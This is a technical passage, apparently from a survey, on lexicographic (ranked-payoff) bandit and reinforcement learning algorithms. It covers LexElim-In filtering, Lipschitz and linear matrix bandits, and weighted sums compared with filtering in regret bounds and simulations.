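Their algorithm LexElim-In avoids this by filtering on all payoffs in every round. It needs a number κ such that an action's advantage over the optimal one on any payoff is at most κ times its largest loss on a more important payoff. An action that passes the first filter loses at most 4c on the first payoff, counting estimation errors, so its advantage on the second is at most 4κc. The algorithm can therefore delete actions more than (2 + 4κ)c below the best on the second payoff. With κ = 1, it can delete the action in the example once c is about 0.06 instead of 0.0025, which takes about 1/600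 as many samples.

LexElim-In can need fewer samples than the theoretical minimum for a single payoff, because it uses additional information. But κ can be very large, as can the weights that replace priorities.

*Lexicographic Lipschitz Bandits* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies problems with infinitely many actions, where similar actions have similar rewards. In the easiest case, regret grows like √T if the learner knows a bound on κ. For two payoffs, the paper also gives an algorithm that does not need this bound, but its regret bound is larger, growing like T^(2/3) in the same case. After a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, before constants.

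### Linear models

Other guarantees apply when rewards are linear functions of known features. For bandits with d features, *Multiple Trade-offs* (Xue, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves a regret bound of about d√T, which is close to the best possible.

Weighted sums also work if κ is known, because κ determines how large the weights must be. With two payoffs, weights of 1 + κ for the first and 1 for the second are enough. *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares weighted sums with filtering. In its model, each action is a matrix, which can represent a pair such as a flight and a hotel, and the reward depends on a linear score of the matrix. With three payoffs and κ = 2, the regret bound for the weighted sum contains the factor 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 for every payoff, while the factors for filtering are about 1.7, 5.2 and 12.1 respectively.

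In their simulations with ten actions and 10,000 rounds, however, the weighted sum had smaller regret on the second and third payoffs. Filtering took 4 seconds per run and the weighted sum took 228, mainly because filtering updated its estimates from the newest sample while the weighted-sum version reprocessed all earlier ones.

Processes with many states are harder, because an action also affects which states come next. *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* (Xue, Bu and colleagues, 2025) proves regret bounds for ranked payoffs when both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in known features. Every finite process fits this model if each state-action pair has its own feature, but a large process then needs many features. The bounds do not apply to the neural networks in the robot experiments, because those networks learn their own features.
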